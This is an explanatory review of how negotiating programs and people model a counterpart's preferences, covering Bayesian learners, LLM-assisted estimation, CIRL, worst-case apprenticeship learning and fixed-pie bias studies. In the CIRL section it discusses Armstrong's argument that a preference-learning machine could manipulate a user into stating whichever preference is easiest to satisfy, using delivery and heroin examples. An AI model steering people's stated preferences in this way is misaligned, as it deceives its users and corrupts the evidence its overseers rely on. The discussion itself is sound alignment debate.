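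These results are dated because the models came from the competitions of 2010 to 2012. The study also left out Hindriks and Tykhonov's original method because it was not designed for more than 1,000 possible deals. A slow model's disadvantage depends on the computer, so the ranking with a time limit could be different today.

Frequency counting has remained in use, though. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that used it and came second in the 2022 competition, with an average utility 0.001 below the winner's. The competition still used additive utilities. In a later test against different agents, ChargingBoul came tenth. De Jonge recently added chapters on harder settings to the textbook, covering negotiations between more than two parties in August 2026 and large and complex negotiations in November. The version history lists no revision of the chapter on opponent modelling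 since it first appeared in July 2025.

ChargingBoul also tries to learn how a counterpart concedes, which is possible because the agents meet repeatedly. After each negotiation it splits the offers it received into an earlier and a later half. If the later half was better for ChargingBoul on average, it adds one to a score and repeats the comparison within that half. It treats a high score as a sign that the counterpart was conceding.

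This test measures concessions by ChargingBoul's own utility, so it assumes that whatever is better for one side is worse for the other. In the negotiation over A and B, the counterpart could first propose an even split and then propose that you take A and it takes B. Your utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the counterpart's would rise by the same amount, but ChargingBoul in your place would classify the second offer as a concession.

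### Combining offers with dialogue

Language models have made it easier for programs to use what a counterpart says as well as what it offers. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, extended Hindriks and Tykhonov's method in this way. A language model extracts statements from the conversation, such as "this party prefers issue B" or "this party prefers option 1 to option 2". The program assumes that the probability of a party expressing a preference for an issue equals that issue's weight, and multiplies this probability by the likelihood of the offer.

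In the example with A and B, a counterpart with the true weights has a 0.8 probability of saying that it cares about B, and one with your weights has a 0.2 probability of saying so. The statement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true weights by four. This means dialogue can make up for a wrong assumption about concessions. If you had wrongly assumed a target of 0.2, the offer would have left you with a probability of 0.12 for the true weights. One such statement would raise it to 0.35, and a second to 0.68.

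Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated negotiation about building a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. The language model GPT-4.1 played all six parties. The program considered 120 rankings of the issues and 720 combinations of shapes, or 86,400 profiles if it paired every ranking with every combination. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties. Each method had 500 runs of 24 rounds. The table shows the results when all six parties used the same method, along with the error in the lead party's estimates of the others' scores.

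| Method | All six parties agreed | At least five agreed, including both with a veto | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and dialogue | 62% | 89% | 159 |
| Offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% | – |

Most of the improvement over having no explicit estimates came from the older method, which uses only offers. Adding dialogue raised the rate of full agreement by another 6 percentage points but slightly lowered the rate of partial agreement. When only the lead party estimated the others' preferences, dialogue barely changed the rate of full agreement (46% with dialogue, 45% without). The mean squared error of 159 means the estimates were typically off by about 13 points, on scores from 0 to 60. The direct guesses were almost as accurate on average, but parties that relied on them reached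 full agreement less often than parties with no explicit estimates.

The method still assumes a form for the preferences in advance. Utilities must be additive, and each issue must have one of a few simple shapes. The weights come from a ranking, which works poorly for a party that cares about only some of the issues. In the test, an environmental group gave 55 of its 100 points to ecology, 45 to infrastructure and none to the remaining three issues. If the program used Hindriks and Tykhonov's formula for the weights, the most important of five issues could never get more than a third of the total. Averaging over profiles wouldn't help, because no profile gives an issue more than that. With offers alone, the estimates for this group had an error of 324, the largest for any party. Dialogue reduced the error to 201, but the language model's direct guesses, which didn't have to follow a ranking,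 had an error of 129.

The program also assumes a pattern of concession, although Konishi and colleagues note that a developer could replace it with another. The program treats an offer and the accompanying statement as independent evidence. This is doubtful because the language model is instructed to consider the proposed deals as well as the conversation, and to find at least one preference for every party. A single offer can therefore count twice, once directly and once through the language model's reading of it.

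Finally, the method assumes that parties are broadly truthful. If the counterpart in the example claimed to care about A, your probability for its true weights would fall from 0.88 to 0.65, even if you had assumed the correct target of 0.8. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to statements that don't match a party's offers and earlier dialogue. But to judge whether a statement matches an offer, the program would again need to know how much utility the party was aiming for.

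## Assuming in advance that interests are opposed or shared

Programs that learn from offers begin with some uncertainty about what the counterpart wants. A simpler program can instead assume, before the first offer, that the counterpart's preferences are either the opposite of its own or identical to them. Either assumption takes almost no computing time and is correct in some settings.

### Haggling over one price

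Opposition is a fair assumption when price is the only issue. Suppose a supplier won't sell for less than $90 and a buyer won't pay more than $110. At any price P in between, the supplier gains P − 90 and the buyer gains 110 − P. The two gains always add up to $20, so every extra dollar for one side comes from the other. But the two sides still share an interest in reaching a deal, because neither gains anything if they fail to agree.

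Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, described a program for this kind of haggling. It assumes that the supplier wants a higher price and tries to learn only the supplier's reservation price, the lowest it would accept. In their example, the buyer considers reservation prices of $100 and $90 equally likely, and knows that suppliers usually ask for 17% more than their reservation price. The supplier then asks for $117. The buyer gives this request a probability of 0.30 if the reservation price is $100 and 0.05 if it is $90, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of $100 from 0.5 to

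0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.857

The buyer's average estimate rises from $95 to $98.57, and it offers that amount. The 17% is an assumption about behaviour, like the assumed targets in multi-issue negotiation, and it can be wrong. The assumption that suppliers prefer higher prices is much safer.

Zeng and Sycara ran 500 simulated negotiations for each of three pairings, with prices from 0 to 100. They drew the supplier's limit at random from 0 to 49 and the buyer's from 50 to 100, so a deal was always possible. To score a deal, they multiplied the supplier's share of the gap between the two limits by the buyer's share. The highest possible score is 0.25, for an even split.

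| Who learns | Average score | Proposals exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

When only the buyer learned, it did better than when both sides learned, at the supplier's expense. If all of those negotiations had ended in the same split, a score of 0.15 would mean that the buyer got about 82% of the gap and the supplier 18%. Learning saved time and changed how the gap was divided, but it could not make the gap larger, because two parties negotiating only a price have no other issues to trade off. The framework allows for several issues, but the experiments used price alone.

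### Negotiators who want to come out ahead

Two parties negotiating over several issues can still be exactly opposed if each cares only about beating the other. In *Strategy Analysis for Competitive Bilateral Multi-Issue Negotiation*, Oishi and Hasebe study negotiators who try to maximise their lead, defined as their own utility minus the counterpart's, and give currency trading and the board game Catan as examples. One side's lead is always the other's deficit, so the two leads sum to zero whatever the issues are.

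In the negotiation over A and B, your weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the counterpart's are 0.2 and 0.8, and you receive shares a and b of the two issues. Your lead is then

(0.8a + 0.2b) − (0.2(1 − a) + 0.8(1 − b)) = a + b − 1

If you take all of A and the counterpart takes all of B, you each get 0.8 and neither of you is ahead. For two negotiators of this kind, the trade is worth no more than the even split. Oishi and Hasebe show that if both sides know each other's preferences and there is a deadline, neither can finish ahead, because the side that is behind would rather walk away.

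Opposed aims still don't justify the opposite model, which sets the counterpart's utility to one minus your own. For the trade, that model gives the counterpart a utility of 0.2 and you a lead of 0.6, when the real lead is zero. A negotiator that wants to win therefore has to know the counterpart's weights to work out whether it is winning. Oishi and Hasebe gave their agents imperfect estimates of the counterpart's preferences and of the counterpart's beliefs about the agents' own preferences. The strategy that used both estimates had the highest average result and the highest winning rate at every level of error they tried.

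### The opposite model with several issues

Most negotiators want a good result for themselves, whether or not the other side also does well. For them, the opposite model fails on the trades that make it worth having several issues in the first place:

| Deal | Your utility | Counterpart's utility under the opposite model | Counterpart's real utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take all of A, the counterpart takes all of B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
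| Each takes half of A and half of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| You take all of B, the counterpart takes all of A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The model ranks the three deals in exactly the wrong order. If you used it and wanted to concede something from the even split, you might offer more of A in return for more of B. You would think you were being generous, but the trade would leave both of you worse off.

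Subtracting the real utility from the estimate shows where the errors occur:

estimate − real utility = 0.6(b − a)

The estimate is right whenever you take the same share of both issues, and least accurate when one side takes all of A and the other takes all of B. It reflects that both of you want more of everything, so the model correctly gives a low score for the counterpart to a deal that gives you nearly all of both issues. Over all possible divisions of A and B, the correlation between the model's estimates and the counterpart's real utilities is 0.47, which is fairly good for an estimate made before any offers are made.

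That correlation disappears when an agent uses the opposite model to choose between bids of nearly equal value to itself. This second fault follows from the model's definition and is not an experimental finding. Under the model, a deal seems better for the counterpart only if it is worse for the agent, so an agent that proposes whichever of these bids seems best for the counterpart always proposes the one worst for itself.

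Suppose you are willing to propose any of three deals, worth between 0.79 and 0.81 to you:

| Your share of A | Your share of B | Your utility | Counterpart's utility under the opposite model | Counterpart's real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 95% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

If you followed the model, you would propose the deal in the bottom row, which is the worst of the three for both you and the counterpart. Picking at random would give you 0.80 on average and the counterpart 0.45. If all three deals were worth 0.80 to you, the model would score them equally and would not help you choose.

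How much the agent loses depends on how wide a range of deals it considers. If the deals are spread evenly over a range of 0.05, an agent that always picks the lowest loses about 0.025 per offer compared with picking at random. This loss is small, but it is larger than the average gain from perfect knowledge of the counterpart's preferences in the comparison of models from the negotiation competition.

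### A good first guess that does worse than none

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting the performance of opponent models in automated negotiation*, tested the opposite model alongside models that learn from offers. They used 1,395 recorded negotiation traces to measure how accurately each model estimated the counterpart's preferences, and 44,800 matches to measure how well agents performed when using each model. They called the opposite model a good initial guess, but in the matches, agents using it did worse than agents using no model.

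The two findings are compatible. A model can score well on accuracy by predicting that a very greedy deal is bad for the other side, but this doesn't help an agent that has already decided how much to ask for. That agent needs to know which of several equally good deals the counterpart would prefer, and the opposite model doesn't provide this information. An agent without a model at least doesn't systematically favour the bid that is worst for itself.

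The models that made fewer assumptions about the counterpart did best. Baarslag and colleagues also found that the models became less accurate as a negotiation went on, even though they had more offers to learn from. When a counterpart doesn't concede in the way a model assumes, each new offer can add to the error, as happened to the Bayesian learner in the A-and-B example.

The opposite model has a different problem, which is that no offer can change it, because it gives the counterpart's true weights a probability of zero. A program could start from the same guess without being certain of it. Suppose you are 90% sure that the counterpart has the same weights as you, and give the remaining 10% to its true weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The counterpart proposes that you take A and it takes B. If you correctly assume that it is aiming for a utility of 0.8, and set σ to 0.3 as before, this offer is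 about 7.4 times as likely under the true weights as under yours. The probability of the true weights rises to 0.45 after one such offer and to 0.86 after two.

### Assuming that interests are shared

You could also assume the reverse, that the counterpart values every deal exactly as you do. In the negotiation over A and B, this gives the right answer for all three deals in the first table of the opposite model's errors. It goes wrong when somebody takes more than their share. If you took everything, you would expect the counterpart to share your utility of 1, when it would get 0. The error is a + b − 1, which is zero for pure trades. The opposite model gets those trades wrong but is right about proportional splits.

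Few people would assume shared interests when negotiating with a stranger, but the assumption makes more sense for a machine whose only purpose is to help somebody. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally models this case, and the model is usually called CIRL.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from two criticisms of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The second is that standard methods assume the person behaves efficiently, which leaves no room for teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

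CIRL treats the two as players in a game with these rules:

- A parameter θ determines the reward function. The human observes θ at the start and the robot doesn't.
- Both know the prior probabilities of the possible values of θ.
- At each step, both see the current situation and choose an action, and each then sees what the other did.
- Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ.

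Because the payoffs are identical, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone having to program either aim separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current situation and the robot's current beliefs about θ. This makes the problem far easier to solve than a general game in which each side has private information, although it is still hard.

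Their main example involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a robot that expects the human to choose this way would infer from the two staples that θ is below 0.5, probably well below, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

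In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A human who acted as if the robot weren't there would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Assuming shared interests therefore changes the model of human behaviour as well. The robot should expect people to demonstrate what they want it to learn, which may differ from what they would do on their own.

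Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated grid world, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions and no real people. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account also visited other rewarding areas, and the robot later made better choices. The teaching worked best when the robot assumed the demonstrator was fairly competent but not perfect. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between reward functions that share the same best path.

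The optimal pair of policies in CIRL is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players with an agreed policy is clearly infeasible when one of them is a person. They also contrast CIRL with employment, where the employee has desires of their own. In their view, a machine's aims differ from its user's only because the user knows something the machine doesn't. CIRL makes this true by definition, but a developer would still have to build a machine that pursues only the user's reward.

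*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a method that solves such games exponentially faster and does not require the human to be rational. The method relies on the human in CIRL having full information, so it still assumes that people know their own reward function.

### Can a cooperative machine manipulate the answer?

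Stuart Armstrong doubted that a machine using CIRL would learn people's preferences faithfully. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), he argued that a machine able to predict and manipulate people could force them to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

In the discussion below the post, he gave the example of a robot that has to deliver something to either the user's home or their office. The office takes more energy to reach, and the robot is penalized for the energy it uses. If the robot's instructions define the right destination as whatever the user says when asked, the robot does best by making the user say "home".

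Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody would naturally set up the problem that way. In the usual Bayesian approach, the user's preference is fixed before the robot acts, and the user's words are only evidence about it. A robot that knowingly controlled what the user said would know that those words were worthless as evidence, while one that didn't realise it was influencing the user would have no reason to try. Christiano wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared.

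A commenter called jessicata made the same point with numbers. Suppose the machine gives a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Taking it is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. Whether or not they have taken any, the machine expects them to report their preference correctly 80% of the time. Giving them heroin then has an expected value of

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

and the machine learns as much by asking first. Nor can it expect the answer to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. It expects to hear "I like it" with a probability of 0.44, which would raise the 40% to about 73%, and "I don't like it" with a probability of 0.56, which would lower it to about 14%. Weighted by how likely they are, the two results average out at 40%, where the machine started.

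Armstrong answered that the result depends on the machine's model of the person. Suppose a machine assumes that people are perfectly rational, and can also predict that someone forced to take heroin would then ask for more. One reward function that fits this behavior is that the person likes heroin provided somebody forces it on them first. Similarly, if a man is ordered at gunpoint to report that he is perfectly happy, an observer who assumes that people always report their preferences correctly will conclude that he enjoys being threatened, whereas a sensible observer will conclude that he is lying. According to its own model, such a machine manipulates nobody, but to an outsider the results look much like manipulation.

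Christiano and Armstrong disagreed less than they seemed to. Christiano's argument does show that a machine with a fixed prior cannot expect to steer its own beliefs. Armstrong's examples are consistent with that, but they show that it is not enough, because a machine can learn without bias and still learn something terrible from a false behavioural model. Christiano agreed that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult, and considered this a more direct criticism of the whole approach. Another commenter, orthonormal, reported that the CIRL team knew about the problem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was planning work on machines that consider a person's reward function and psychology jointly. Jessicata warned that even unlimited data might not show which combination of the two was right.

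### People who don't know what they want

CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she wants the best-paid job she can get, and confirms it when asked. If the assistant assumes that she knows her reward function, it has little reason to ask anything else. If it allows that she may not have thought it through, it might ask whether she would still want the job if she had to move away from her family.

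For larger questions, Armstrong thought the machine would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what that means. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought some variant of CIRL might be sufficient, once other technical problems were solved, if people had well-defined values and were irrational only in predictable ways. He worried that some researchers believed people were actually like this. Christiano described a more hopeful view, which he attributed to Stuart Russell, a co-author of CIRL, though he said he might have misunderstood it. On this view, people have preferences about how to think through moral questions, and a machine could learn those preferences and then do the thinking in a way that people endorse.

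*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, published ten years after CIRL and also co-written by Russell, drops part of the assumption by allowing that the person may still be finding out what they like, as when someone tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The machine only watches, though. The closest earlier study, by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in 2019, had a robot assist a person who was learning which of several options gave the highest reward, but did not try to infer the rewards. Both studies assume a true reward function that stays the same while the person discovers it, so neither covers someone whose tastes change because of what the machine recommends.

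### Guarding against the worst case

A cautious negotiator can prepare for a hostile counterpart without believing that the counterpart is hostile. The belief that interests are opposed is a prediction about what the other side wants, whereas a worst-case rule is a way to choose an action under uncertainty. The rule selects the action whose worst possible result is least bad, however improbable that result may be.

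In a two-player zero-sum game, believing that interests are opposed and following a worst-case rule lead to the same choice. Zeng and Sycara explain that this is convenient because each side's best move normally depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects in return, and so on. A player in a zero-sum game can stop this regress by assuming that the opponent will do its worst. But when interests are not opposed, a negotiator who believes they are will misjudge which deals the counterpart would welcome, whereas one who only follows a worst-case rule can view the counterpart accurately and still play safe.

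Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use an imaginary adversary in this second way. An apprentice watches an expert and has to choose a policy without knowing the reward function. It knows only that the reward is a weighted sum of certain features, such as a car's speed and its avoidance of collisions, and that more of each feature is better. Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and the environment chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert:

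guaranteed advantage = maximum over policies of the minimum over weights of Σ weight × (apprentice's feature total − expert's feature total)

The adversary in this set-up is a mathematical device for finding a policy that holds up whatever the true weights are; nobody wants the apprentice to fail. Since the weights are positive and sum to one, the worst case for any policy is that all the weight falls on the feature where the policy does worst relative to the expert.

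To find the policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features and works out the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight from the features on which this policy compares well with the expert to those on which it compares badly, and repeats. At the end, the apprentice picks one of the resulting policies at random and sticks to it. Syed and Schapire prove that, apart from a small error, this does at least as well as the expert under the true weights, provided the features determine the reward. The guaranteed advantage is never negative, because the apprentice can always match the expert.

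They tried the method on a simulated three-lane motorway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| Expert | Expert's driving | Apprentice's driving |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Slow and trying to crash | Slow, 2.23 collisions per second, often off the road | Medium speed, no collisions, always on the road |
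| None | – | Medium speed, no collisions, always on the road |

An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which tries to match the expert's feature totals, reproduced the driving of both experts, including the crashes. The worst-case method did better because it could use the knowledge that collisions are bad.

Its caution can leave the user worse off, as the experiments show. Without an expert, the apprentice drove only as fast as it could without risking a collision. In this simulation, medium speed scores 0.75 on the speed feature and full speed scores 1, so a user who cared only about speed would lose a quarter of the available reward. With the fast expert, the same caution kept the apprentice driving fast and having collisions, even though it could avoid them all at medium speed. To be sure of doing as well as this expert, it had to match the expert's speed, in case speed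 was all that mattered. The safe choice therefore depends on what the apprentice's performance is compared with.

Assuming opposed interests limits the apprentice most when it doesn't know which features are good. A designer who is unsure whether people want more or less of something can include the feature twice, once with its sign reversed. But then any departure from the expert can count against the apprentice. If it drives a little faster than the expert, the adversary puts all the weight on driving slowly, and vice versa. Syed and Schapire show that the guaranteed advantage falls to zero and the apprentice mimics the expert, so an apprentice that didn't know whether collisions were good or bad would have copied the driver who was trying to crash.

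Negotiators lose out in a similar way when they keep their preferences secret. Baarslag and colleagues note in their survey that sharing this information could benefit both sides, but that negotiators withhold it for fear of exploitation. A negotiator can withhold it without believing that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

Applying a worst-case rule to the counterpart's weights causes the same kind of loss. Suppose you want a utility of 0.8 from the negotiation over A and B, and want to leave the counterpart as much as possible so that it accepts. If you know only that its weights are positive and sum to one, the safest proposal is to take 80% of each issue, which gives the counterpart 0.2 whatever its weights are. If you took all of A and left it all of B, it might get almost nothing, because it might care almost entirely about A. With its real weights, however, that trade would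 give it 0.8, so the cautious proposal leaves it 0.6 worse off and may lose you the deal.

A little knowledge about the counterpart's preferences prevents this loss. If you learn only that the counterpart cares no more about A than about B, the trade guarantees it at least 0.5, and every other deal worth 0.8 to you guarantees it less, so the worst-case rule recommends the trade. The opposite model would still assign the counterpart a utility of 0.2 for all these deals.

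## How people assume opposed interests in negotiation

People often begin a negotiation expecting the counterpart's interests to be directly opposed to their own, which is roughly the assumption in the opposite model. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie assumption, because if a pie can't grow, a bigger slice for one person means a smaller one for the other. Unlike the opposite model, people can revise this assumption once they start talking, and those who do so early tend to earn more.

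### A car sale with four issues

Much of the later research builds on two studies in Thompson and Hastie's *Social perception in negotiation* (1990). *To Err is Human* (Drake, 1995) describes one of their tasks, in which 180 people bargained as buyers and sellers of a car. They had to settle the financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate, with five options for each. Two issues were worth more to one side and two to the other, so both could gain by trading.

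To measure beliefs, Thompson and Hastie asked each negotiator to estimate what the counterpart would earn from every option. They asked before the negotiation, after five minutes and at the end. Somebody who assumes a fixed pie will write down their own payoffs in reverse order. For example, a seller who can earn between nothing and $4,000 from the financing will guess that the buyer can earn between $4,000 and nothing, in the same steps. The guess can be wrong in two ways:

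| Option | Seller's payoff | Seller's guess for the buyer | Buyer's real payoff if the issue matters less to the buyer | Buyer's real payoff if both want the same option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $4,000 | $1,600 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $800 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $400 | $3,000 |
| 5 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |

Thompson and Hastie call the first mistake the fixed-sum error. The seller is right that the buyer would prefer option 1, but wrong to think that the issue matters as much to the buyer as to the seller. Moving from option 1 to option 5 would gain the seller $4,000 and cost the buyer only $1,600, and the seller could make up the buyer's loss on another issue. The second mistake, the incompatibility error, occurs when both sides want option 5 but the seller expects the buyer to oppose it.

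Thompson and Hastie found that most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. In Drake's account of the car sale, nearly all the negotiators made this fixed-sum error. Negotiators did most of their learning about the other side's interests within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie added that people's beliefs before the negotiation did not predict how much they earned, but their beliefs after the first five minutes did. They found this encouraging because it suggests that a novice who arrives with the wrong idea can still do well. But if nearly everybody arrives with the same wrong idea, it can't explain why some people earn more than others, even if it costs all of them money. The link between early learning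 and earnings is also only a correlation, and people who ask good questions in the first five minutes may be better negotiators in other ways too.

Asking people how much their counterpart would earn from every option shows whether they thought a better deal existed. If the researchers had asked only about the final deal, many people who believed in a fixed pie might have answered "about the same as me", because they thought they had split the pie evenly.

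### Missing a shared preference

Failing to trade one issue for another and failing to recognise shared preferences turned out to be unrelated errors, so correcting one may not correct the other. Thompson (1992), in *A method for examining learning in negotiation*, found that as negotiators gained experience, they got better at trading issues but worse at recognising issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. Full feedback limited this decline but made no difference to trading. Perhaps practice at trading teaches people to treat every issue as something to trade. Negotiators who compromise on a shared preference also won't discover the mistake unless somebody reveals what the other side wanted.

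The most widely quoted figure for this error comes from *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003), a newsletter article for managers. In a simulated negotiation over eight issues, the two sides had the same preference on two, but 39% of pairs failed to agree on the shared favourite for at least one of them. Bazerman credits the simulation to Leigh Thompson but doesn't name the publication, so it is unclear whether the figure comes from her studies with Hastie, which reported only that "a substantial number" of negotiators missed shared interests. If failures on the two issues were independent, 39% would mean a failure rate of about 22% per issue.

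The 39% figure counts only bad deals, and mistaken beliefs were more common. Even pairs who settled on the option they both wanted often thought they had beaten the other side on it. Bazerman warns that these imagined victories can make people overconfident in their ability to persuade.

In Bazerman's example of how assuming opposed interests goes wrong, a company wants to train its employees more so that they can do more kinds of work. The employees also want more training, because it would make their jobs more secure. An employee who expects the company to resist may ask for only a little training, or offer to give something up for it, and the company may accept.

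Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements were pervasive. They also noted that people sometimes settle for an outcome that is worse for both sides even when they realise that their interests are compatible, so a mistaken belief that their interests are opposed cannot explain every lose-lose agreement.

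In the experiments in *They saw a negotiation*, observers with no stake in a negotiation were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. Greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but made observers who sided with one party less accurate. So the conversation contained evidence of the shared interests, but taking a side made it harder to notice.

### Why people expect opposition

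One explanation is that people who know little about a counterpart's priorities substitute their own. Pietroni, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) write in *Emotions as Strategic Information* that negotiators tend to assume the other side wants the same things and values them in the same way. In the negotiation over A and B, you would assume that your counterpart gives them the same weights as you do, which amounts to the opposite model.

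Projection explains the fixed-sum error better than the incompatibility error. An employee who wants more training and projects this wish onto the company would conclude, correctly, that the company wants it too. To expect a conflict, the employee must assume both that the issue matters as much to the company and that the company wants the opposite. This extra assumption may be one reason the two errors don't tend to occur together.

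The assumption is sometimes correct, as when two parties haggle over a single price. People also seem to adjust their expectations to the subject. According to *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000), the belief is stronger when people negotiate over interests than when they disagree over ideas. Drake expected negotiators with a more collectivist outlook to make fewer fixed-sum errors. Outlook had an effect, but it was no larger than that of other features of the situation.

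The laboratory tasks can't show how often people are wrong to assume opposed interests in everyday life, because researchers design the tasks to contain trades that benefit both sides and usually tell participants only their own payoffs. Bazerman thinks purely win-lose negotiations are a small minority, since business deals usually involve delivery, service, financing and many other terms besides price.

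Someone who expects opposition may also misread what the other side offers. Bazerman quotes US congressman Floyd Spence, who reasoned during the Cold War that the Soviet Union would accept an arms treaty only if it was in Soviet interests, and that such a treaty couldn't be in American interests. By this reasoning, every treaty the Soviet Union would sign is bad for the United States, although both countries would be better off without a nuclear war.

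Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger tested a milder form of the same reasoning in 1990. They asked two groups of people about one arms reduction proposal, and told one group that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and the other that it came from President Reagan. Bazerman reports the answers:

| Who the proposal favours | "Gorbachev's" proposal | "Reagan's" proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | 56% | 27% |
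| Both equally | 28% | 45% |
| The United States | 16% | 27% |

Considering who made a proposal can be reasonable, because leaders rarely propose things that hurt their own country. But a proposal can benefit both sides, and far fewer people considered that possible when the proposal came from Gorbachev.

### What weakens the belief

In *Unfixing the fixed-pie*, De Dreu, Koole and Steinel (2000) found that holding negotiators accountable, so that they expected to justify how they negotiated, weakened their fixed-pie belief in face-to-face talks and led to more deals that served both sides. Accountable negotiators might have asked more questions, so a second experiment gave everybody the same information. Accountable negotiators still revised their beliefs more, which suggests that they thought harder about what they had learned.

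Accountability may do less to reduce fixed-pie bias, the assumption that the parties' interests are opposed, when negotiators belong to the same group. *How to dissolve fixed‐pie bias in negotiation?* (Liu, Liu and Zhang, 2016) reports a simulation with 256 participants in which negotiators who revised their mental model of the negotiation became less biased. When accountability was high, participants revised the assumption less if they faced a member of their own group than if they faced an outsider, but group membership made no such difference when accountability was low.

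People can also learn from a counterpart who never states any preferences. Pietroni and colleagues had 98 students sell computers to a buyer who, unknown to the students, was simulated by a program. Hard disk quality was worth up to 33 points to the student, and monitor quality up to 17. After each of the first three offers, the buyer sent a written reaction expressing anger or happiness about each issue separately.

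When the buyer was happy about the hard disk and angry about the monitor, this suggested that the buyer cared mainly about the monitor, which mattered less to the students. The students' fixed-pie belief weakened, and they negotiated more in the way that leads to a good trade. The reverse pattern of emotions strengthened the belief. A second experiment got the same results using photographs of angry and happy faces instead of typed messages.

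For a more direct test, Bazerman recommends making several offers at once that are equally good for you. In the negotiation over A and B, you could offer the counterpart either all of B or a quarter of A, which are worth the same to you. A counterpart with your weights wouldn't care which it got, but this one would much prefer all of B, so its choice would immediately show you that the pie isn't fixed.

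Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “Fixed” Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations*, found in three studies that the fixed-pie belief was weaker when more than two parties negotiated. Montgomery (2020), in *Research*, a summary for Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the first study compared pairs with groups of three and measured the belief after people had prepared but before they met. The talks therefore can't have caused the difference. The larger groups cooperated more, and their deals were as efficient as those of the pairs, although theorists had expected the extra complexity to make the deals less efficient.

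One possible reason is that three people can't all be exact opposites of each other. If Ann wants the opposite of what Ben and Cara each want, then Ben and Cara want the same thing.

Kern and colleagues also combined their published results with those from studies they had run but not published, to get a conservative estimate of the effect. Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work, so averaging only the published ones can make an effect look larger than it is.

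In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found that when at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and earned more in total than two individuals did. Teams of friends judged interests less accurately than teams of non-friends, and reached fewer deals that increased the two sides' total earnings.

### The fixed-pie lie

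A negotiator who has noticed a shared interest can profit from a counterpart who hasn't. Suppose a company and an employee both want the employee to move to another city. If the employee pretends to dislike the idea, they can "give in" and ask for a higher salary in return. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants in a laboratory simulation used this kind of tactic in 28% of negotiations. Some lied outright, and others kept quiet when the counterpart offered what they wanted.

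The trick led to favourable results, and negotiators used it less often when both sides had realised that they agreed. The best predictor of those results was how much a negotiator aimed to get, rather than how accurately they understood the other side.

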